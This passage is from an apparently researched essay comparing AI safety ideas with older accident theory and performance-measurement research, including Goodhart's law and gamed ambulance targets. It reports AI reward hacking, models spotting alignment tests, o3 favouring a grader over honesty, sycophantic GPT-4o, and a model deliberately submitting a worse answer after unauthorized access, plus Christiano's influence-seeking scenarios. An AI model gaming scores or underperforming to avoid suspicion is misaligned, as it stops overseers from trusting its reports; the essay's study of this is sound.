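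The accident at Three Mile Island had a precedent, which is awkward for Perrow's claim that nobody can foresee a normal accident. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the flow of water. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers. His colleagues debated, mislaid and misunderstood the memo until after Three Mile Island, when the company quickly sent it out. Perrow answered that warnings stand out only afterwards, since utilities were filing about 2,000 reports of possible safety problems a year. He added that the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the experts then went back to something closer to the old ones. These are good reasons not to despise the people who ignored the memo, but weaker reasons to call the accident inevitable, because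 operators who had read it might well have kept the water on.

Perrow wrote the book because he had found no coherent theory of accidents among either engineers or social scientists. But Leveson and colleagues point out that he was not the first social scientist to study major accidents. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had published a book in 1978 in which he argued that disasters develop over years while people overlook or misread the signs. Perrow's emphasis on the design of the technology is distinct enough to count as his own, but anyone who wants AI safety researchers to credit the subject's originator should probably not send them to Perrow.

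### Organizations that seldom fail

Some researchers thought Perrow had drawn his conclusions from the wrong organizations. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, conceded that experience seemed to support him, but wanted to know why a few hazardous organizations had so few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. An officer described a carrier by telling them to imagine San Francisco airport with a crew of 20-year-olds and a single short runway that rocks and is wet with salt water and oil. Almost the entire crew changed every forty months, and nobody had written down how the whole ship worked.

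The researchers thought the constant turnover helped, because it forced the ship to become "one gigantic school" in which nearly everyone was both teaching and learning. Long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. Authority also shifted between people more than formal rank suggested. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations if they saw a danger, and would not be punished for a false alarm. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparations, the risks at sea visibly increased.

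The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. Perrow reports that high-reliability theory did worse. But the same record could mean that the Americans had been lucky or that their defences had worked well, and Leveson and colleagues complained that neither side had a method for deciding between these explanations.

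### Leveson's alternative

Leveson, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that both sides described engineering too loosely. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous part of his chart, yet no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident and airliners are very safe. He put mining in a much safer part, although mines have killed a great many people. He also admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Perrow defended the theory by citing a 1999 study of the petroleum industry that measured complexity and coupling more directly and supported him. The theory is still hard to test because it allows a dangerous system to run for decades without a catastrophe.

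The case for high-reliability organizations had a different flaw. Its supporters studied what organizations with good records did, without checking whether organizations with bad records did the same. The carriers were also operating in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flights in bad weather, and their technology had changed slowly. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake, so their system is loosely coupled. Even the junior sailor's power to stop a landing works only because stopping is nearly always safe at sea, whereas a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of a plane taking off.

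Leveson and colleagues objected most strongly to the assumption that a system is safe if all its parts are reliable. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part had worked as specified. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal, which was normal. The software was written to treat such a signal as a sign of landing, so it switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Spare legs or a second copy of the software would not have prevented the crash, because nothing had broken.

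Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Her method, STAMP, starts with the states that a system must never enter, such as a lander's engines being off while it is still above the ground. Analysts then ask who or what is supposed to prevent each state, from the software up through managers to regulators and legislators, and what information reaches them. Accidents often happen because a controller is wrong about the situation, as the lander's software was about its altitude and the operators at Three Mile Island were about the relief valve. The method also covers pressure from schedules and budgets. When the team modelled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, they found that rushing development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because of the extra rework, and made the design much less safe. An AI company thinking of cutting its testing from six months to two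 would want to know whether the same holds for AI.

### Accidents in AI safety papers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave machine learning researchers a practical agenda for preventing accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. Its example was an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to its goal, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting. The paper drew on work outside its field, citing the economist Charles Goodhart and crediting engineers who had mathematically verified an aircraft collision avoidance system, but it did not draw on the study of accidents. Its list of about 170 references includes neither Perrow nor Leveson.

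Leveson's work is closer than Perrow's to what Amodei and colleagues needed. Perrow was concerned with interactions among many parts, while most of their problems arise when a single system learns or pursues the wrong thing. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a designer should ask a robot to do its task subject to "common-sense constraints on the environment". Seven years earlier, Leveson and colleagues had written that a chemical plant exists to make chemicals, and that not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it may do so. Both groups also noticed that stopping can be dangerous, as it is for Leveson's pilot over the busy airport. Amodei and colleagues met this problem when they considered judging a robot's side effects against what would happen if it did nothing, since the robot might, for instance, be carrying a heavy box.

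Engineers can list the substances that a chemical plant must not release, whereas nobody can list every object that a robot must not break. Amodei and colleagues therefore proposed that a machine might learn a general reluctance to disrupt things by practising many different tasks. Leveson's method does not include this idea, so their paper does more than rename her work.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that their problems had "received so little study in the past". This was fair to machine learning but not to engineering, where Leveson had spent years studying accidents caused by software that did exactly what its specification required. They also remarked that unexpected harm occurs in almost any engineering discipline, but named no one who studied it, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned social scientists only in general. An ordinary search for "software" and "accidents" would have found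 Leveson, so the charge of careless omission seems reasonable. Amodei and colleagues taught readers to examine the robot's objective, but not to ask who had approved the robot for office use or whether reports of broken vases reached the manufacturer.

The charge fails for *Organizational Risks*, a chapter of the 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. They name Perrow and his book, explain why he thought accidents inevitable, and add that at Three Mile Island a yellow maintenance tag hid the lights that would have shown a closed valve. They argue that AI developers are worse placed than nuclear engineers, who have a good theory of how reactors work. They want developers to concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. They also recommend the habits of high-reliability organizations, but warn that these are not a panacea.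 That warning could have been stronger, because La Porte, one of the researchers on the carriers, had described such organizations as having nearly full knowledge of their technology, and Hendrycks and his co-authors stress that AI developers lack such knowledge.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) applied Perrow's theory to AI in a peer-reviewed essay, *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* They credited Perrow throughout, as well as Matthijs Maas (2018) and Alan Chan (2021), who had already used his work on AI. They judged AI systems complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few products fed one model's output straight into another. They expected this to change, and imagined a self-driving car that takes instructions from a language model with access to the brakes. Asking the driver to confirm each operation, they suggested, would loosen the coupling. They also added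 two properties to Perrow's. AI models are accessible to almost anyone, whereas few people can build a reactor, and they are incomplete, meaning that people use them even though they work only some of the time.

Papers that credit Perrow do not always read him accurately. Bianchi and colleagues write that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, and Hendrycks and colleagues use Chernobyl and Challenger to show that accidents are inevitable. Perrow himself denied that either was a normal accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Better training and management can prevent an accident like Chernobyl, but Perrow thought that the only protection against a normal accident was to redesign the system, shrink it or shut it down. Bianchi and colleagues dismiss shutting it down in a sentence, saying that "abandoning AI is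 not an option". Perrow had heard the same claim about dams and nuclear power, and thought that people should compare such systems with the alternatives before accepting it.

### What the safety engineers object to

Safety engineers have criticized AI researchers' approach to safety as well as their missing citations. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher, argued in 2022 that improving the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. He and the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji also compared the categories in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real incidents, and found that the categories captured some of what had gone wrong but left out much of the social setting. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objected in 2023 that AI researchers were confusing safety with alignment. A system may do what its developers intended and still hurt somebody,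 so in her view an assessment should begin with a particular use and the harm it could do.

These arguments concern method, so they would have force even if every AI paper cited Leveson. They apply less well to AI safety research as a whole than to its early technical papers. Khlaaf herself was the lead author of a hazard analysis of code-writing models that OpenAI published in 2022. David Krueger, whose complaint about the word "accident" came up earlier, co-wrote a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it originated in the British nuclear industry more than 60 years ago. The AI researchers kept the engineers' term, so readers can easily find the older literature.

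In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) examine how the meaning of "safety" has widened. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and intentional aggression by a stronger child, and now covers single incidents and adults at work. Fearnley and Habli start from the common safety-engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI researchers and officials have extended it sideways, to injustice and human extinction, and downwards, to milder harms such as low mood after long conversations with a chatbot.

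Fearnley and Habli's evidence consists mainly of quotations. The British government's AI Safety Institute treated bias and effects on democracy as safety issues, and researchers have proposed adding mental health to safety tests. Fearnley and Habli see some advantages in this broader definition, because developers now have to say which harms they mean, but they also see drawbacks. After the international AI summit of 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A regulator with such a broad task may do none of it well.

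The quotations show that people now use the word very broadly, but they don't show that a single concept has spread. Yudkowsky and his colleagues worried about extinction from early on, so for them the meaning did not spread from engineering. Extinction also seems an odd example of a new kind of harm, because engineers have always counted deaths as harm. Fearnley and Habli reply in effect that existential risk includes the loss of human autonomy, which is a better example. They decline to say whether the change is good or bad, and they describe AI safety researchers as having inherited aims and methods from safety science. That is close to the opposite of the claim that AI researchers ignored safety engineering, so citing them in support of it is a mistake.

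### Parts with goals

Perrow and Leveson wrote mostly about machines that have no stake in the outcome. At Three Mile Island, a cheap indicator misled the operators about the relief valve, and a better indicator would have solved that problem for good. An AI model, however, may behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment test. A better test may then give the model more to recognise. A second model that checks the first may also share its faults, especially if the developer trained both in the same way.

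This problem is partly familiar from the older work, because accident investigators have always had to deal with people who pursue goals and know when an inspector is coming. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and made the engine run cleaner until the test ended. But engineers had written that software, and investigators could find it and ask the engineers why they wrote it. A model may learn to do the same thing in training without anyone intending it, and Perrow's theory doesn't explain how to look for this behavior.

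Leveson advises engineers to remove unnecessary complexity and separate a system's parts, which is also difficult to do inside a neural network. Developers do not lay out the internal parts of a large model, so they can mostly separate only what surrounds it, such as its access to files, money and other programs.

An incident from April 2025 shows how much of the theory still applies. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By OpenAI's account, the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they apparently weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. The new version did well on the standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users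 liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update.

Perrow would have recognised most of this, including the harmless-looking changes that interacted, the instruments that gave reassuring readings and the warning that seemed important only afterwards. But he probably would not have called it a normal accident, because OpenAI could have prevented it by testing for a fault its staff had already discussed. Leveson's account fits better, since the people who approved the release had a false picture of the model and no measurement they could have used to correct it.

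The system was also loosely coupled. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions within days and then restored the previous version in about 24 hours. Nobody at Three Mile Island could undo the damage to the reactor core. If the same update had gone to AI agents making payments without supervision, OpenAI could have restored the old model just as quickly, but doing so would not have recovered the money.

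## Goodhart's law, bureaucratic targets and reward hacking

OpenAI treated a thumbs-up from a user as a sign that GPT-4o had given a good answer, but people also give a thumbs-up to flattery. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure like this becomes less reliable once people or machines are rewarded for scoring well on it. AI safety researchers often use the name, which comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, so nobody can fairly accuse them of hiding the idea's origin in social science. A critic could still complain that the name credits the wrong person, because Goodhart was writing about the money supply, and people who studied organizations had described much the same problem in offices, factories and police work well before him.

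### Rules, quotas and money

In 1938 Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published a review of ways to evaluate American city services such as policing, libraries and public health. According to *holding accountability to account*, they concluded that numbers were mostly unsuitable. Most services have several purposes, which are hard to define and harder to weigh against each other. It was also impossible to tell whether one city did better than another because its staff worked harder or because conditions there were easier. These problems would exist even if nobody changed their behaviour in response to the numbers.

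Robert Merton described such a change of behaviour in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy. An organization trains officials to follow rules because the rules serve some purpose. The officials' careers depend on following the rules, and in time they do so even where it defeats the purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica on an American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required. These officials, however, were following a rule rather than trying to raise a score.

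V. F. Ridgway came much closer to the modern idea in 1956, in an article on the harm that performance measures can do. Martin summarizes Ridgway's cases in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*. A public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed and found few people jobs. A law enforcement agency required its investigators to complete eight cases a month, so towards the end of the month they picked easy ones and let urgent, difficult ones wait. Factory managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs.

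Ridgway also considered using more measures as a remedy. Managers with several separate measures must guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Combining the measures into one weighted score gives managers less reason to neglect one part of the job for another, but the US Air Force had tried this and found that it caused tension between crews and distorted what they told each other. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* highlights another of his points, that employees tend to read even a measure collected purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. Ridgway thought measurement was useful but warned that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease", in a passage that Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”* reprints.

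Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he stated his law in 1975. Economists had found a fairly steady relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, which suggested that the Bank could control the quantity of money by changing interest rates. The relationship broke down after a 1971 reform let banks compete more freely for deposits. Goodhart remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". AI researchers often quote the line, as in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about AI systems that are part of the world they reason about.

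In the same year Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, published an article about organizations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. Kerr (1995) updated the article in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, and the journal's editor described it as "part of the lexicon". Boettger and Greer (1994) raised a good objection to Kerr's argument in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argued that modern organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that looks foolish may be a sensible way to do this.

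In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. A school that teaches to the test, for example, may end up with misleading scores and worse lessons. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who had put the law in similar terms the year before.

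These authors were describing related but distinct problems. Goodhart's banks were competing for deposits, not trying to score well on a measure, and their competition spoiled a relationship that the Bank of England wanted to use. Ridgway's investigators, by contrast, knew exactly which number their superiors were watching. Strathern's sentence covers both cases, which helps to explain its popularity, but it doesn't specify how badly or how quickly a measure will fail.

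### Eight minutes

Social scientists have studied one target closely enough to answer both questions in part. From 1996 English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes, but few did. In 2002 the government made this a key target in its "star ratings" of ambulance trusts, the public bodies that ran the services. Each trust received zero to three stars, newspapers printed the results, and the chief executive of a zero-star trust might lose their job. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet economic planning.

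Reported performance improved. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that only 3 of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01, when the worst reached 42 per cent of category A calls in time. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts met it and the worst reached 68 per cent. The ratings included no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and in every year of the period only one trust reached 75 per cent of those within eight minutes. Wales had the same category A target but no star ratings. Its service missed the target, so the Welsh government lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those too.

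Inspectors then looked at the recorded response times. The number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but in some trusts there was a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after. This strongly suggested that staff had rewritten times between eight and nine minutes. The inspectors found "corrections" of this kind in about a third of trusts.

Trusts could also improve their figures without falsifying records. They could decide for themselves which calls belonged in category A, and the proportion ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50. Staff alleged that some trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people in time. According to Bevan and Hamblin, many people in the service felt that a crew who arrived after 8.01 minutes and saved the patient had officially failed. Every minute of delay matters medically,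 and the eighth is not special, but response times affected a trust's rating only through whether crews arrived within eight minutes. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests, 6 per cent of patients survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8 per cent would have survived if help had arrived within eight minutes, and 10 per cent if it had arrived within five.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, since nobody had systematically audited the figures. Bevan and Hamblin could give a better answer because inspectors had estimated that even the most dramatic corrections added at most 6 per cent to a trust's performance, while reported performance had risen by up to 20 per cent. Much of the gain was therefore probably genuine, which is a better result than Strathern's sentence alone would suggest. However, the estimate does not allow for generous classification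 of calls or the moving of ambulances.

Elsewhere in the health service, one hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and this figure is probably too low.

The gaming also continued after it was discovered. Inspectors had named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders, yet its control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that services also sent several vehicles to the same call to make sure one arrived in time, and that one in four vehicles turned back before reaching the patient. In 2017 the health service in England replaced the eight-minute threshold with a target for the average response time to the most serious calls, so staff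 no longer had a special reason to change a time just over eight minutes to one just under.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In reward hacking, the AI version of this behaviour, a system scores well on its training signal without doing what its developers wanted the signal to measure. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained on a boat-racing game, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without ever finishing the race. Using human judges does not solve the problem. In another experiment, a robot hand trained on people's feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

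*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures like these into four kinds. Regressional Goodhart occurs because any imperfect measure contains some error, so picking the highest score partly means picking the most favorable error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the search for high scores leads to unfamiliar conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. For example, a formula that predicts storm damage from measured wind speed will fail in a hurricane if the instruments read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

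Causal Goodhart happens when the person using the measure changes whatever made it informative. Somebody who builds windmills wherever a model predicts strong winds may build so many that they slow the wind. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story, which they call "supposed", that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives a better documented case from Hanoi under French rule. The authorities paid for rat tails, so the catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

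Ridgway and Kerr wrote almost entirely about the adversarial kind, which also includes the altered ambulance times. The taxonomy adds a useful distinction, because the kinds have different remedies. One can correct for regressional error by discounting high scores, and avoid the extremal kind by not optimizing far beyond familiar conditions. Neither precaution will stop an ambulance controller from altering times to keep his job, since he can adapt to whatever formula the ministry adopts.

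*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) builds on the categories to discuss real cases from online business, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies them to AI agents that write software. An agent told to maximize test coverage, for example, may write tests that run every line of a program without checking whether any of it works. The paper counts 2,243 attempts with "hollow" implementations, which pass the automatic check but do little else, and classes them as extremal. It treats unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, as a causal problem. Good programmers tend to write them, but an agent can add them without doing the careful work that usually goes with them.

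### What a score of 3 is worth

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a developer has a large number of possible answers from a chatbot and wants the best one. Each answer has a true value V, which the developer cannot see, and a measured score M, which is V plus an error E. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of an answer with score m is then

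m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)),

which here is m/2. An answer that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. The other half of the score is luck, because a value of 1.5 with an error of 1.5 is a much likelier way to reach 3 than a value of 3 with no error at all. With an error variance of 4, the same score would be worth only 0.6.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Francis Galton described it in the 1880s when he compared the heights of parents and children. Manheim and Garrabrant's word "regressional" recalls his term, but they give "Tails come apart" as the effect's other name and cite a 2014 forum post for it, although the underlying result is in any statistics textbook. This is the closest parallel to Tai's formula in their paper.

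In this form, the effect is disappointing but not dangerous. An answer that scores 4 is worth 2 and one that scores 6 is worth 3, so the developer should still take the highest score available. The danger comes from occasional enormous errors. Suppose the measurement is faulty for one answer in a hundred, and the error for those answers has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

| Measured score | Expected value, no faulty measurements | Share of answers with this score that are faulty | Expected value, one in a hundred faulty |
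|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% | 1.48 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7% | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 39% | 1.53 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 91% | 0.34 |

The faults hardly matter at a score of 3 but account for nearly all of a score of 6, because a good answer with an ordinary error almost never scores that high. A developer who required a 6 would do much worse than one who accepted a 4, and not much better than one who picked at random and got 0 on average.

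This mixture imitates a heavy-tailed error only over the range in the table. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large errors remain far more common than under a normal curve, however far out one goes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the severity of Goodhart's law depends critically on these tails. They call the law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal. This case is more realistic because a chatbot, for instance, may well flatter users most when its answer is worst.

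None of the social scientists had this result. A manager cannot use Strathern's sentence to tell a measure that will disappoint from one that will mislead. The mathematics points to the largest errors, so a developer might learn more by checking the few top-scoring answers by hand than by improving the measure's average accuracy.

### Watching true quality fall

Developers commonly train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a chatbot is optimized too strongly against those predictions. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller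 proxy models on most of these labels, optimized a chatbot against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

In the simpler of two methods, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. As n grew, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, although the proxy's score kept on rising. The gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write. The number α reflects how much good the first steps do, and β reflects how fast the proxy's flaws take over. The score is highest at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains have gone. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d reached 2.5 and would be back at 0 when d reached 5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying up to 1,000 answers at a time, and it then accurately predicted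 the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot itself changes, they found a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

Larger proxies and more data made the decline gentler. Surprisingly, a larger chatbot did not exploit the proxy any more than a small one. Penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, a common precaution, had much the same effect as stopping training early.

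Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal effect, because with normally distributed error alone, as in the second column of the table above, true value never falls as the score rises. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when the answers have become far too long.

Bevan and Hood could not have drawn such a curve for ambulances, because they had no equivalent of the gold model and no way to raise the pressure on a trust step by step. The experiment therefore adds to the older work. But the gold model was a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment leaves out the errors people make when judging answers. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were not capable enough to produce the adversarial effect, and that their formulas might fail for models that were.

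### Models that side with the grader

By 2026 some models were reasoning openly about how a grader would score them. This matters because a model that pursues what its developers intend behaves the same as one that pursues a high score, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by training two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

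Højmark and colleagues tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

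The same tendency appeared with preferences with no moral content, such as whether to write a for-loop or a more compact expression. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, while the balance between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model, with a version that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

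The trend was not equally strong in every test. The invented documents also seem to have had the side effect of making honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same model had before reading them. This affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between copies. The models were also unreleased intermediate versions, so the percentages don't show how often a finished product would break a promise.

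Bevan and Hood had already distinguished the two kinds of agent that Højmark and colleagues were trying to tell apart. "Honest triers" share the government's aims and don't manipulate the figures, while "reactive gamers" broadly share the aims but will game the system when they have reason and opportunity. Bevan and Hood also saw that a minister who learns only that a trust has met its target cannot tell which kind is running it. They suspected a trend like the one in o3, with honest managers learning that honesty put them at a disadvantage and turning into gamers. They compared this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. But they had to draw their inferences from scattered inspections, because nobody can run an experiment on identical ambulance trusts that hold opposite beliefs about the ministry.

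### Whom the name leaves out

Manheim and Garrabrant list seven references: Goodhart, Campbell, an article by Jeffery Rodamar about which of the two came first, a book on the cobra effect by the German economist Horst Siebert, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and two pieces that began as forum posts. Merton, Ridgway, Kerr and Strathern are missing. In a footnote, however, they say that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence" and that their categories do not match what the earlier authors meant. Manheim's later article *Building less-flawed metrics* uses the term "Goodhart-Campbell dynamics", which credits both men.

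Other AI papers vary in whom they credit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites Goodhart in its discussion of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues are more careful than most people who quote the modern wording, tracing it to Hoskin and the main ideas to Campbell and Goodhart, but they do not mention Merton, Ridgway or Kerr. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* credits Strathern. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) says that the principle first appeared in economics, which overlooks Ridgway's paper, published 19 years before Goodhart's.

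Even papers that credit Goodhart can misdate his law. Bevan and Hood write that he arrived at it by analysing the failure of British money supply targets in the 1980s, and Bevan and Hamblin repeat this, but he had published it in 1975. Both papers cite a 1984 book in which the law appeared again. The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer, and he credited Merton with the idea.

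The charge of rediscovery without credit therefore fails for Goodhart and Campbell but has some merit for the organizational studies, where the omission seems mildly careless. Kerr's article was standard reading in management, but someone who searched only for "Goodhart's law" could easily miss Ridgway, who wrote about "performance measurements" before the law had a name.

AI researchers are far from alone in this. In 2023 Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza published an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* on what they called proxy failure. They proposed a single mechanism behind examples from education, economics, neuroscience, ecology and machine learning. They argued that whenever people or natural selection reward an imperfect stand-in for a goal, the reward creates pressure that tends to make it a worse stand-in. Peahens, for instance, may choose mates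 with fine tails because such tails are a sign of health, and over many generations the tails grow far beyond what health requires. Commentaries published with the article added cases from animal welfare science and psychological testing.

A collection of examples cannot prove that each field found the idea independently. Strathern, for example, got it from Goodhart by way of Hoskin. But the biologist Ronald Fisher had explained how such exaggerated tails could evolve by 1930, before any of the social scientists discussed here had written on the subject, so he plainly did not get the idea from them. Merton would have regarded the whole collection as a good example of a "multiple", his term for a discovery made independently by more than one person.

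Claims of originality also appear outside AI research. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, a 2022 paper, notes "to our knowledge for the first time" that any proxy measure in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. Ridgway had said in 1956 that even a measure collected only for information changes what employees try to do. The newer claim is broader, since Ridgway was writing about single organizations, but the phrase "for the first time" is hard to defend.

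Reading Ridgway would probably not have changed what Gao and colleagues did. Developers who combine several training signals into one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, might have learned more from him. He examined how people respond when their superiors add up several performance measures, and he found no combination free of side effects.

The studies of Soviet planning that Bevan and Hood drew on describe how planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. A wise factory director would therefore fulfil 105 per cent of the plan but never 125, for fear of the next year's target. This gaming produces scores that are too low, whereas most research on reward hacking focuses on scores that are too high. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar case from Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, and it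 deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The motives differed, but an inspector who investigated only the best results would have missed both cases.

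## Agency problems in economics and in AI alignment

Ridgway described what happens inside one organization that rewards the wrong number. In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, asked what would happen if a whole society did so with much better tools. He doubted that a single malicious AI would seize power by surprise, and described two other scenarios.

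In his first story, machine learning helps people reach goals they can measure quickly far more than goals they can't. A campaigner can find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Bob ought to. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and the police reduce complaints by suppressing them. People correct the measures until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. They may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

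In the second story, developers train AI by searching through a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own sake will also score well, because good scores are how it gets influence. If developers favour systems that seem nice, they give influence-seekers a reason to seem nice. These systems might behave well until a war or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from many failures at once. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such systems.

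He also wrote that none of these concerns was novel. He compared the early loss of control to "principal-agent problems in human institutions" and distinguished his second story from normal accidents. He therefore knew of two bodies of social science close to his subject, but he cited nobody from either. Unlike Tai, he did not claim originality, so a critic can accuse him only of omitting attribution.

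### Hanson's objection

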